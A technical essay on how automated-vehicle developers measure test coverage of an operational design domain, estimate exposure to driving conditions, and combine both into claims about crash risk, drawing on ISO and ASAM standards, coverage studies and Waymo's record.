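Both sets include both kinds of road and both kinds of weather, so both get a full score on each attribute. Yet neither covers the ODD, and one of the tests in the lower row is outside it. Scoring each attribute separately also cannot distinguish this ODD from one that allows motorways in rain, because the two ODDs use the same values. Comparing combinations of road and weather gives an overlap of three out of four.

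Like a checklist, the calculation treats the ODD as a set of separate subsets, one per attribute, so it leaves out any rule that links two attributes.

### What coverage studies have found

The clearest published figures on how many combinations tests cover come from spaceflight. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* lists test suites that engineers designed by conventional methods, without aiming for any particular coverage, and gives the share of combinations each suite contains. The NIST report *NISTIR 7878* defines measures for calculating this coverage for any existing test suite.

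| Test suite | Pairs | Triples | 4-way | 5-way | 6-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94.0% | 83.1% | 66.8% | 53.6% | Not given |
| Spacecraft component control | 96.2% | 91.7% | 81.9% | 65.8% | 46.7% |

Experienced engineers evidently cover most pairs of values without trying to, but miss a growing share of *t*-way combinations as *t* rises. Coverage would probably be lower for a driving developer, because most settings in the spacecraft control example have only two values. Any two of those settings usually form four pairs, while two attributes with four values each form 16.

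Some evidence suggests that choosing tests by combinations also works well for vehicles. *Feature-Interaction Sampling for Scenario-based Testing of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a study listed by NIST, measured how many faults planted in software the tests revealed. Choosing scenarios by the combinations they covered revealed about as many faults with far less testing. Planted faults are a convenient measure, but they may be easier to trigger than a camera's failure to recognise something unusual.

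De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp measured the coverage of recorded driving, which developers use to create tests. Their data came from drones filming six sites on German motorways and contained more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as if it were the automated one, and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a cut-in or a vehicle ahead slowing down. They gave each scenario any of 18 tags that applied, such as "truck" or "vehicle in front in the left lane".

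Their main measure checks whether every tag occurs often enough in every category. If *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and *n* is the number wanted, then

coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over every tag and category. The minimum stops common scenarios from making up for rare ones. With 18 tags and ten categories there are 180 combinations, and the data reached 100% for *n* = 10. The rarest combination occurred 12 times: the car changes lane with a vehicle behind it in the next lane, while some vehicle nearby moves to the right.

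For *n* = 100, nine of the 180 combinations have too few scenarios, and the published counts give a coverage of 96.6%. This formula gives partial credit, so a combination with 12 of the 100 scenarios counts as 0.12 of a covered combination. ASAM's method counts only the combinations that meet the minimum, which would give 171 out of 180, or 95%. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a developer who has some tests in every combination but too few to meet the minimum in any of them.

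The more serious limitation is that all 18 tags describe other vehicles' type, position and motion. None describes rain, darkness, road works or the type of road, so the 100% would be the same if every recording had been made in dry daylight. De Gelder and colleagues recommend taking the tags from the ODD, using those that another standard, ISO 34504, provides to match ISO 34503. Even then, their formula pairs each tag only with a category, so it would not show that all the scenarios in rain took place by day.

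De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, there was no other vehicle, or none was doing anything on their list. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised the figure to 100%, and this would be sensible because driving on an open road is part of driving on a motorway. But they point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also produce 100% while capturing almost nothing of interest. Errors in the software that detects scenarios can also inflate the figure, for example by counting a cut-in that never happened.

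Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational design domain driven coverage*, start from the ODD instead of from recordings. They divide the ODD into types of scenario, each with parameters such as speeds and distances, and calculate its coverage from that of the parameters. They assume that the statistical distribution of each parameter is known. They then use clustering to select representative tests, which they say requires significantly fewer scenarios. They demonstrate the approach on a simplified intersection.

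According to the 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues, this calculation treats each continuous parameter individually, so it does not consider combinations. Suppose the tests for a cut-in scenario include a fast car that leaves a short gap and a slow car that leaves a long one. The tests cover both speeds and both gaps, but not the slow car with the short gap, which is the most dangerous of the four combinations because it gives the automated car the least time to brake. The calculation also assumes that the chosen scenario types cover the whole ODD, which is a large part of what a developer wants to establish.

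Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, extend the method by proposing acceptance criteria based on both the coverage of the parameters and the uncertainty that comes from dividing them into classes. They demonstrate the criteria on two types of scenario, far fewer than an ODD contains, using distributions taken from recorded traffic. The criteria could serve as the kind of pass mark that the ISO standards leave open.

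A list of untested scenarios may help developers more than a coverage percentage, because they can use the list to plan the next test drive. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes a formal method that sorts recorded test drives into a tree of features and reports which scenarios and combinations of features have not yet occurred.

### Where the cuts fall

All these measures, including the ones with widths, depend on someone's judgement about which conditions are similar enough to treat as the same. BSI's class of low ambient light runs from 1 to 2,000 lux. A test at 1,500 lux, under heavy cloud at midday, covers that class, and so does a test at 5 lux, when a camera can see far less. Similarly, a test in rain at 8 mm/h covers BSI's "heavy" band, which extends to 50 mm/h.

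Weissensteiner and Stettinger acknowledge that dividing parameters into classes introduces an error in locating where a vehicle passes and where it fails. If one class contains speeds from 40 to 60 km/h and the feature fails above 55, a successful test at 50 will not reveal the failure. Finer classes reduce this error but quickly increase the number of cells to test. If the developer in the ten-attribute example splits every class in two, the number of cells rises from about one million to 8¹⁰, or about one billion. A set with one test in every old cell then covers only one in 1,024 of the new cells.

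It is also debatable who should choose the cuts. Weissensteiner and Stettinger want the method to be independent of any particular driving system so that results from different manufacturers are comparable, which suits a regulator. But whether 5 lux and 1,500 lux are similar depends on the camera, and if manufacturers followed Hawkins's advice to add detail only where it affects the vehicle, they would each choose different cuts. A sensible compromise would be a common set of classes for reporting, which a manufacturer could divide further but not merge.

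Researchers have not found a general rule for this. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier researchers who concluded that neither sorting values into classes nor testing their combinations offers a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. One alternative is to look inside the driving software. The 2025 review describes "neuron coverage", the proportion of units in a neural network that the tests activate at least once. This measure doesn't depend on human categories such as fog, but it is hard to explain to a regulator what an inactive neuron means for safety.

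### What happens inside a covered cell

An ODD doesn't specify what particular road users do, so its cells don't either. A developer could test the dry-motorway feature in every permitted combination of light, traffic density and lane width without ever testing it against a van that cuts in and brakes. To include behaviour in the count, the developer has to classify it as well. With the ten categories that de Gelder and colleagues used, the million cells in the example become ten million, and each would still include every possible gap and braking rate.

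Coverage also counts a test whatever its result, so a car that crashed in every cell of its ODD would have 100% coverage. Weissensteiner and Stettinger mention that coverage could in theory be determined as a ratio of passed and failed scenarios, but that is closer to a pass rate, and combining the two would make the number harder to interpret. A score of 80% could mean that the car passed every test in four-fifths of the ODD and the rest was untested, which calls for more tests, or that it failed a fifth of its tests throughout the ODD, which calls for improving the car.

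The count also applies only to the software version that was tested. Waymo's school bus fault appeared with a new release, so tests of the previous release could not have revealed it, however many cells they had covered. A developer who reuses old coverage figures for new software has to show that the change could not have affected the results, or run the tests again.

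## What can be claimed about how often conditions occur?

A vehicle's exposure to the conditions in a cell of the ODD is the share of its time it spends in them. Full coverage of the ODD doesn't show whether that share is half or ten minutes a year. The taxonomies contain no frequencies. BSI's PAS 1883 lists volcanic ash alongside rainfall without indicating that ash is much rarer. Developers have to take frequencies from weather records, road inventories, traffic counts and vehicle logs, each of which describes one place during one period.

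### Joining the records to the ODD

A taxonomy makes these records easier to use because it fixes units and classes. BSI adopted units for rain, wind and cloud that weather services also use. To estimate a car's exposure to heavy rain, an analyst can look up the rainfall at the place and time of each minute driven, sort the minutes into BSI's bands, and divide the number in the heavy band by the total.

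ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD describes much the same calculation and adds that the statistics must use classes compatible with the taxonomy's. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, OpenODD allows exposure to be measured statistically. The analyst still has to find the data and, where the taxonomy has no unit, as with BSI's traffic density, invent the classes.

The records also differ in what they count. Weather stations count every hour equally, even at 4 a.m., when few people drive. Road inventories count every kilometre equally, regardless of traffic. In Great Britain, motorways make up about 1% of road length but carry about a fifth of the traffic. ASAM suggests measuring the size of an ODD by the percentage of German road kilometres that suit a feature. That would show how much of the road network the feature could use, but not how much of people's driving it could do.

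Even for a single car, a condition's share of driving time can differ greatly from its share of distance. A car that spends 20 hours in heavy traffic at 20 km/h and 80 hours outside it at 100 km/h covers 400 km in heavy traffic and 8,000 km elsewhere. Heavy traffic then accounts for 20% of the time but only 4.8% of the distance.

Such sums are easy to get wrong, and two examples in an ASAM draft contain slips. One divides a country's weather into 50% sunshine, 30% rain, 10% snow and 20% outside the ODD, which adds up to 110%. A program could catch this by checking that the shares add up to 100%. In the other, the ODD allows any weather except snowfall, but the sample code calculates the share of unsuitable weather as one minus the share of snowfall. If it snowed 5% of the time, the code would give the unsuitable share as 95% instead of 5%.

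Test logs don't measure how often conditions occur in customers' driving, although engineers have often labelled them with the ODD's classes already. Engineers choose tests to be difficult or informative, so a test programme can be 30% rain regardless of how often customers will drive in rain. A scenario approach examines how safely a system responds to a given scenario, however rare it is. DGITM (2023), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport, raises the related question of how a small selection of scenarios can be consistent with a calculation based on the probability of every event. To reconcile the two, a developer needs exposure data from outside the tests.

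### Exposure classes in hazard analysis

Car makers already classify exposure under ISO 26262, the standard on hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The standard has four main exposure classes, which analysts can assign either by the share of operating time a situation takes up or by how often it occurs.

| Class | Share of average operating time | How often the situation arises |
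|---|---|---|
| E1 | No figure | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2 | Below 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3 | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | Above 10% | On almost every drive |

Brief events need to be rated by how often they occur, using the right-hand column. ASAM gives the example of emergency braking that happens no more than five times a year. If each instance lasts three seconds, the total is at most 15 seconds a year, which is too small a share of operating time to be meaningful. Rated by frequency, the braking happens "a few times a year", which puts it in E2.

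In a hazard analysis, engineers combine the exposure class with ratings for severity and controllability (how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm). The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the relevant parts. For a hazard with the highest severity and the poorest controllability, E2 leads to ASIL B, E3 to ASIL C and E4 to ASIL D. The classes are so wide that a rough estimate is often enough. For example, rain is E3 whether it occurs during 3% or 8% of driving time.

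Splitting a situation into smaller ones can lower its exposure class. Rain that occurs during 8% of driving time is E3. If an analyst divides it into ten kinds of rainy driving that each take up 0.8%, each kind is E2, even though the car is in the rain just as often. ISO 26262 therefore requires analysts to make sure that the level of detail does not lower the ASIL inappropriately.

An ODD taxonomy makes this mistake easy because it produces so many cells. The previous section's example of ten attributes with four values each had 1,048,576 cells, and at most 100 of them could each occur 1% or more of the time. An analyst who rated each cell separately would give nearly all of them E2 or lower. It is better to group all the cells in which a fault would cause the same harm and add up their shares of the time.

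*ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish project on safety arguments for automated vehicles, describes a method in which developers set an acceptable frequency for incidents of each severity instead of rating situations. This removes the incentive to split situations, but someone still has to estimate how often incidents will happen, which depends partly on how often the car meets the conditions that lead to them.

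### Conditions that occur together

Most hazards involve a combination of conditions, and exposure to the combination cannot be calculated from exposure to each condition alone. Suppose it rains during 8% of driving time and the road is slippery during 5%. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of the time. But rain makes roads slippery, and if half of rainy driving is on slippery roads, they coincide 4% of the time.

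| Conditions | If independent | If half of rainy driving is slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, slippery road | 0.4% | 4% |
| Rain, good grip | 7.6% | 4% |
| No rain, slippery road | 4.6% | 1% |
| No rain, good grip | 87.4% | 91% |

Both columns have the same totals for rain and for slippery road, so they can't be told apart using weather records alone or friction records alone. The overlap is ten times larger in the right-hand column, which raises its exposure class from E2 to E3. For a hazard with the worst severity and controllability, the required level rises from ASIL B to ASIL C.

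The totals do provide an upper limit, because two conditions can't coincide more often than the rarer one occurs. Rain and slippery road therefore coincide at most 5% of the time. Without data on the combination, an analyst can safely use that limit, which here gives the correct class. The limit is less useful for longer combinations such as rain, night, a bend and a cyclist, because the share of the rarest condition could be far above how often all four coincide.

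ASAM warns in its concept paper that exposures to separate attributes are generally not independent. For a combination such as night, rain, motorway and light traffic, it suggests a table of values or a probability distribution, but marks the method "n/a for now". The gap is understandable because such a table needs so much data. In the ten-attribute example, 30 numbers are enough if all the attributes are independent, since each attribute has four shares and the fourth follows from the other three. Without independence, a complete table needs 1,048,575 numbers. Describing how each pair of attributes depends on each other adds only 405 numbers to the original 30. These would capture the link between rain and a slippery road, but would miss any risk that depends on three conditions occurring together.

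Counting combinations directly in recorded driving avoids the assumption of independence, but the counts quickly become small. The rarest of the 180 combinations in the German motorway data that de Gelder and colleagues used occurred 12 times in just over 40,000 km, or about once every 3,300 km. From chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from once every 1,900 km to once every 6,500 km. The full uncertainty is larger, because drones filmed the vehicles at only six sites, and drone filming favours calm, dry daylight.

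SHRP2, which ASAM suggests as a source for estimating how often scenarios occur, covers a much wider range of driving. This American study put cameras and other sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers between 2010 and 2013. Its figures would also need adjusting, because the researchers deliberately recruited many young and elderly drivers, who may drive at different times from other drivers. The volunteers also all drove themselves, and a commuter might make longer or later trips in an automated car.

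### Allowing a condition if it is rare

The definition of an ODD can also include exposure. ASAM points out that pedestrians occasionally walk on motorways, for example after a breakdown. If an ODD excludes pedestrians altogether, the feature leaves its ODD whenever one appears, but a manufacturer that includes them without qualification seems to promise that the feature can drive among crowds.

The concept paper uses a "qualifier", a label that attaches a probability to a condition. In the rule `SUITABLE Freeway EXCEPT WHEN Pedestrians@P8`, P8 stands for a rate below one occurrence in 10⁸ hours. The rate comes from outside the vehicle and applies to a wide area over a long period, so the car doesn't have to estimate it while driving.

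The "except when" wording of this rule conflicts with its formal logic. ASAM defines `Pedestrians@P8` as true when pedestrians are rarer than the limit, so "except when" would exclude motorways where pedestrians are rare and allow those where they are common. Under the formal logic, which ASAM gives later, a motorway is inside the ODD if no pedestrian is present *or* P8 is true.

| Pedestrians on this motorway | One present now? | No qualifier | ASAM's formal logic | ASAM's first definition |
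|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer than the limit | No | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Rarer than the limit | Yes | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| More common | No | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| More common | Yes | Outside | Outside | Inside |

The formal logic is closer to what ASAM intended. Under it, a feature remains inside its ODD when a pedestrian appears on a motorway where pedestrians are rare, so the feature must be able to handle that pedestrian. The qualifier therefore doesn't excuse a manufacturer from preparing for rare events.

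ASAM also wants qualifiers to prevent "flickering", in which a car repeatedly leaves and re-enters its ODD as it detects pedestrians. Under the formal logic, the qualifiers prevent flickering only where pedestrians are rare, and there it would seldom happen anyway. On a motorway where pedestrians are common, the feature would still be inside its ODD until one appeared. In one passage ASAM explains "not present" as a probability of zero, which would exclude such a motorway even when it was empty. This rule is better because the boundary would depend on the road rather than on whether a pedestrian was there at that moment.

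Combining qualifiers creates another problem. C2 means that the system detects pedestrians with more than 99% confidence, and ASAM joins it to P8 with "or". A motorway with frequent pedestrians would therefore be inside the ODD whenever the detector was that confident. But a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 67 metres to stop from 110 km/h, so confidently detecting someone 30 metres ahead would not prevent a collision. The same concept paper advises against putting engineering concepts like this in an ODD, which seems right.

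ASAM's summary of OpenODD 1.0.0, the standard that followed, lists taxonomies, modular rules for inclusion and exclusion, and translation between formats among the main features. It doesn't mention probability qualifiers or exposure. The summary may omit optional features, but qualifiers seem unlikely to have become central to the standard.

### Could anyone show that pedestrians are that rare?

If pedestrians appear at random at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). This falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one pedestrian every 11,400 years or so on average, an analyst therefore needs about 300 million hours of driving without seeing a pedestrian.

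Waymo's first 100 million driverless miles took about 4 million hours at an average of 25 mph, and most of them were on city streets. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven on motorways for 500 hours a year, would take six years to log the 300 million hours needed. Its software would also have to make almost no false detections, or people would have to check each detection.

ASAM proposes using accident records to estimate how often a condition occurs. In its example, the A9 motorway in Germany has one pedestrian accident a year. The analyst divides that accident by the number of vehicles that passed the place where it happened, assigns zero to every other section, and averages the sections, weighted by traffic. Accident records omit pedestrians who weren't in an accident, so they can only give a lower limit on how often vehicles encounter pedestrians.

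The A9 example would probably still fail the P8 test. Suppose 50,000 vehicles a day drive the whole length of the motorway, about 530 km, at 100 km/h. That adds up to about 97 million hours of driving a year, so the P8 limit would be roughly one encounter with a pedestrian a year. The single accident already reaches that limit. If one person walks along the hard shoulder for ten minutes, about 350 vehicles pass in both directions combined, and each pass counts separately under ASAM's rules.

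Those 350 sightings involve only one person, so they are far from independent. ASAM calls treating sightings as independent a "conservative assumption", but the assumption is optimistic because, as ASAM itself states, it lowers the estimated probability and so makes a danger look rarer.

The unit of the limit is also unclear. ASAM defines P8 first as a rate per hour and later as a probability below 10⁻⁸, without specifying a period. Elsewhere it divides driving into ten-second segments. If the probability applies to each segment, a limit of 10⁻⁸ allows one occurrence in about 278,000 hours, which is 360 times as frequent as one in 10⁸ hours. A developer could therefore meet the per-segment limit while far exceeding the hourly one.

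How often pedestrians occur also depends on which ones are counted. ASAM advises hazard analysts to leave out drivers who get out of their cars in a traffic jam. This makes sense for analyzing high-speed collisions, but a traffic-jam feature will encounter those people and must not move off while they are standing between the cars.

A limit of one pedestrian in 10,000 hours would be much easier to establish, because it would require only about 30,000 hours without a sighting. Developers could use it to decide which motorways to include first, but it would allow about 10,000 times as many pedestrians as P8.

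### Season, place and the operator's choices

An exposure figure is correct only for a particular population of trips. Suppose rain fills 14% of driving time in winter, 2% in summer, and 8% in spring and autumn. If people drive equally in every season, the annual average is 8%, which is E3. For a feature launched in December, exposure to rain would be E4 for the first three months.

Location matters just as much, including for how people behave. ASAM notes that how often drivers run red lights depends heavily on the country's driving culture, on whether the road is in a busy city or the countryside, and on how recently the light changed. A developer who moves from Germany to Italy can keep the same ODD entry for traffic lights but needs a new estimate of how often people ignore them.

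*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a structure that could help with this. It separates the ODD, which sets the limits of the system, from the "use case", which groups the operating conditions of an intended use, and suggests organising both in the same way so that one ODD can serve several use cases. Exposure figures fit naturally with the use case. In one of Warg's examples, a person drives a truck out of a terminal and the automated system takes over on the highway. A haulage company could count how often that truck meets rain, road works or a closed lane, but another company with the same truck would need its own counts.

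The authors mainly want to ensure that the vehicle doesn't leave its ODD, and they offer four general strategies for this. Staying inside the ODD also matters for exposure, because a frequency measured there is not evidence about driving outside it. A later proposal, *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and Törngren, 2026), uses the ODD to support the models and assumptions behind quantitative safety requirements. An assumption about exposure can only be as reliable as the match between the ODD and the roads where the data were collected.

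The ODD's rules also change exposure. The main-road feature from earlier sections may use A-roads in any weather but motorways only in the dry. Suppose its owner spends 60% of driving time on motorways and 40% on A-roads, and it rains 8% of the time on both. The feature can then be active for 95.2% of driving time, made up of the 40% on A-roads and the 55.2% on dry motorways. Rain on A-roads accounts for 3.2% of driving time, so the feature spends only 3.4% of its active time in rain.

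How much of a commercial fleet's driving takes place in a given condition depends heavily on when people order rides. If it rains 8% of the time but demand is 50% higher when it rains, then 11.5% of the driving is in rain, and the exposure class rises from E3 to E4. An operator that suspends service in storms lowers that share. Its logs will contain hardly any storms, however common they are in the city, so the logs will be of little use to an operator that wants to drive through storms.

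Waymo's operations show that exposure can change abruptly. An annual average would spread the dark traffic signals of the San Francisco power cut over the whole year, even though Waymo's cars met them all in one day. Kelety reported in 2026 that Waymo had suspended freeway rides in every market, which cut the freeway share of its passenger service to zero and raised the share on city streets.

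## When do coverage and exposure add up to a claim about risk?

Coverage and exposure support a claim about risk only if the developer also knows how often the system fails in each cell. The overall risk is then a weighted sum. Let *e*ᵢ be the share of trips that fall in cell *i*, and *f*ᵢ the chance that such a trip ends in a failure, for example a crash that injures someone. Let *u* be the share of trips on which the vehicle meets a condition the taxonomy does not represent, and *g* the chance of failure on those trips. For a trip picked at random, the chance of failure is

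*R* = Σ *e*ᵢ*f*ᵢ + *ug*,

where the shares *e*ᵢ and *u* add up to 1. A trip over spilled gravel, for instance, counts under *u*.

The table applies the formula to an invented robotaxi service.

| Conditions | Share of trips | Failures per 100,000 such trips | Contribution to failures per 100,000 trips overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
| Dry, night | 31.9% | 2 | 0.64 |
| Rain | 8% | 10 | 0.80 |
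| Not in the taxonomy | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| All trips | 100% | | 3.04 |

Rain accounts for 8% of the trips and about a quarter of the risk. The conditions missing from the taxonomy account for a third of the risk, although they affect only one trip in 1,000. Testing only the other three rows would give 100% coverage and a risk estimate of 2.04, which is a third too low.

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a version of this sum. They multiply the exposure of each scenario by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then integrate over all the scenarios in the ODD. They estimate exposure from recorded driving and the other two factors from simulation. In practice, the integral can include only scenarios that someone has recorded or thought of, so it corresponds to the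 sum without *ug*. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD includes, in its list of things a safety engineer would want, an estimate of the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios that validation did not cover.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) breaks the risk from each scenario into steps that engineers can estimate separately. Suppose another car cuts in closely once every ten hours. The system brakes too late in one such case out of 1,000, one late reaction in 20 leads to a collision, and one collision in ten injures someone. The injury rate is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one injury every 2 million hours. Estimating each step takes far less data than measuring the injury rate directly, but if one estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the result.

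### What the sum assumes

Testers have to sample the trips within each cell in their real-world proportions. Suppose lorries throw up blinding spray on 10% of rainy trips, and the system fails on one in 1,000 of those and on no others. The true failure rate in rain is then 1 in 10,000. A team that runs half its rain tests in spray will estimate 1 in 2,000, and a team that never tests in spray will estimate zero. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) also relies on real-world proportions. For each general type of scenario, such as a cut-in, it requires a probability for every specific version. These probabilities should approximate the real world, and the proposal assumes that someone else will calculate them.

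If the sampling is fair, the average will be right even if failure rates vary within a cell. The rates need to be similar when a few tests represent a whole cell, or when the mix of conditions inside the cell changes. The safety integrity framework relies on a strong form of this assumption because it treats the scenario as the main influence on the system's behaviour, the collision and the injury, and includes no further factors, so in the rain example it would ignore the spray.

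The 2020 proposal's limits are also questionable, because it limits the rate of events of a given severity separately for each type of scenario. With 1,000 types, each just below the limit, the total rate could be almost 1,000 times the limit. As with exposure classes, dividing scenarios into finer types would make the result look better. A limit on the total rate would prevent this.

Exposures have to be correct for combinations of conditions. In the previous section's example, treating rain and slippery roads as independent would make that combination's contribution to the risk ten times too small. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that exposure also depends partly on the system. Drivers cut in more often in front of a car that leaves a long gap than one that follows closely, so records of human driving may give the wrong exposure for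 an automated car, even on the same streets.

If a claim about risk rests on simulation, the simulated failure rates have to match the real ones. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated episodes with the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The module crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave it perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so this rate excludes crashes that poor perception would cause. The simulated drivers may also have behaved more or less dangerously than real ones. The figure is therefore good evidence that the planner had serious faults but weaker evidence of its crash rate on real streets. Op den Camp and de Gelder hold that test results have value in a safety case only if the developer has validated the simulator, the scenario database and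 the sampling methods.

### What 30,000 trips without a failure can show

Suppose a company samples 30,000 trips at random from its real operation, and none fails. By the same calculation as for pedestrians on motorways, the 95% upper bound on the risk of failure per trip is about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The company needs no cells or exposure figures for this calculation, because a random sample includes each condition in roughly its real proportion.

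*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the bound means that if the true failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This differs from the probability that the rate is below the bound, which depends on what engineers had reason to believe before testing.

For example, suppose the failure rate is either 1 in 100,000 trips or just over 1 in 10,000. The chance of completing 30,000 trips without a failure is 74% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one. After 30,000 trips without a failure, an engineer who was 80% confident in the lower rate before the test should be 98% confident, and one who was 10% confident should be 62% confident. The 2020 study uses conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a partial statement of prior belief, such as "80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", and derives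 the least favourable conclusion consistent with it. A researcher who has worked on the problem adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that strong claims remain hard to prove this way.

Suppose the company kept its cars in the depot during storms and power cuts, but plans to run through them in future, when they will make up 0.1% of trips. The 30,000 trips contain no information about those conditions. In the worst case, every trip in them fails, which adds 1 in 1,000 to the risk, ten times the original bound. Collecting more of the same data barely helps, because 3 million trips without a failure would reduce the bound on the sampled conditions to one in a million but leave the total just above 1 in 1,000. If the company had sampled these conditions in proportion, about 30 of the 30,000 trips would have taken place in them, and the original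 bound would have needed no addition.

The worst case assumes that a car crashes on every trip during a power cut, which is unlikely. If tests showed that at most one such trip in ten ends in a crash, the added risk would fall to 1 in 10,000. But testers can set such a limit only for a condition that someone has identified.

The developer can try to put an upper bound on *u*, the share of trips on which unidentified conditions occur, by having reviewers examine 30,000 randomly chosen trips for anything the taxonomy cannot describe. If they found nothing, *u* would be below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and if they found three such trips, it would be below about 1 in 3,900. This seems to be the most practical way to bound the last term, although it depends on what reviewers notice, and they would probably miss the street art that a neural network mistook for a bus.

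*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses the scenarios in an ODD and their exposure per hour of driving to find a range of parameters that real driving exceeds only at a chosen rate. For a scenario in which the car ahead slows down, the method could find the braking force that a vehicle encounters once in 10,000 hours. A developer who tests up to that force then knows how often to expect harder braking. The method sets limits for the scenarios already listed but can't estimate how often an unlisted scenario will occur.

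### Rare events that are common in total

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that the real world may contain so many kinds of surprise that developers cannot make a vehicle safe simply by driving it, finding failures and fixing them. His argument depends on how the risk is distributed among those kinds. Suppose unusual events cause failures on one trip in 1,000 in each of two cities. One city has 30 kinds of event, each occurring once in 30,000 trips. The other has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million trips.

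| | 30 kinds of event | 10,000 kinds of event |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected in 30,000 trips | 30 | 30 |
| Share of kinds that appear at least once | 63% | 0.3% |
| Risk left after engineers fix every kind they saw | 1 in 2,700 trips | About 1 in 1,000 trips |

The test results look much the same in both cities, but fixing the failures removes nearly two-thirds of the risk in one city and almost none in the other. An engineer can distinguish the two cases by checking whether different failures have the same cause. If almost every failure has a new cause, most of the causes have not yet appeared in testing.

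Koopman accepts that engineers can generalise from one unusual situation to a whole class of them. If the 10,000 kinds of situation form 100 classes of 100, and seeing one member lets engineers fix its entire class, 30,000 trips would remove about a quarter of the risk. Engineers could use a taxonomy to guess which events are related, though its groups would have to reflect which situations the vehicle handles poorly.

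A later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares severe crashes to a lottery's grand prize. A modest sample of tickets will probably not include it, yet it matters more than all the small prizes. For the same reason, a developer should not judge a missing condition by its frequency alone. In the invented robotaxi service, the least common condition in the table contributed the most risk.

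The heavy tail is a hypothesis, and Koopman writes in his post that it *could* defeat simple testing. The tail's heaviness may differ between a fixed shuttle route and a whole city. The robotaxi record since 2018 shows that a company can achieve low crash rates on city streets despite the tail, although fleet-wide events such as the San Francisco power cut still surprise companies.

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is inadequate, even when no part has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, and it has separate clauses on the residual risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

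The known scenarios don't correspond exactly to Σ *e*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, nor the unknown ones to *ug*. A combination of low sun, wet road and worn lane markings may be an unknown hazard even though the taxonomy has an entry for each. Dark traffic signals were a known scenario for Waymo although BSI's taxonomy had no evident entry for them. A complete list of attributes would therefore not eliminate unknown hazards, and developers can prepare for some known hazards without one.

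According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 requires developers to set acceptance criteria for residual risk and to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets them. It also requires monitoring after release, which may include checking whether the original estimate of residual risk was accurate. This is sensible because the pre-release estimate depends on assumptions that only operation can test.

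### What miles in service have shown

Operating the vehicles can also provide a crash rate directly, without a taxonomy. The classic objection is that this takes too long. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need about 12 years. For some claims, they found that the distance rises to hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

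By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Distance is no longer the obstacle it was in 2016, at least for Waymo, but most of those miles came after the public launch. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* makes the same distinction for airliners, saying that regulators can see that most large types have had low accident rates, but that it is hard to tell in advance whether a new type will.

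Peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers have grown along with the fleet. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises work by Waymo's Kusano and colleagues, who in 2024 found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over 7.1 million miles. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a comparison by Di Lillo and colleagues based on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles.

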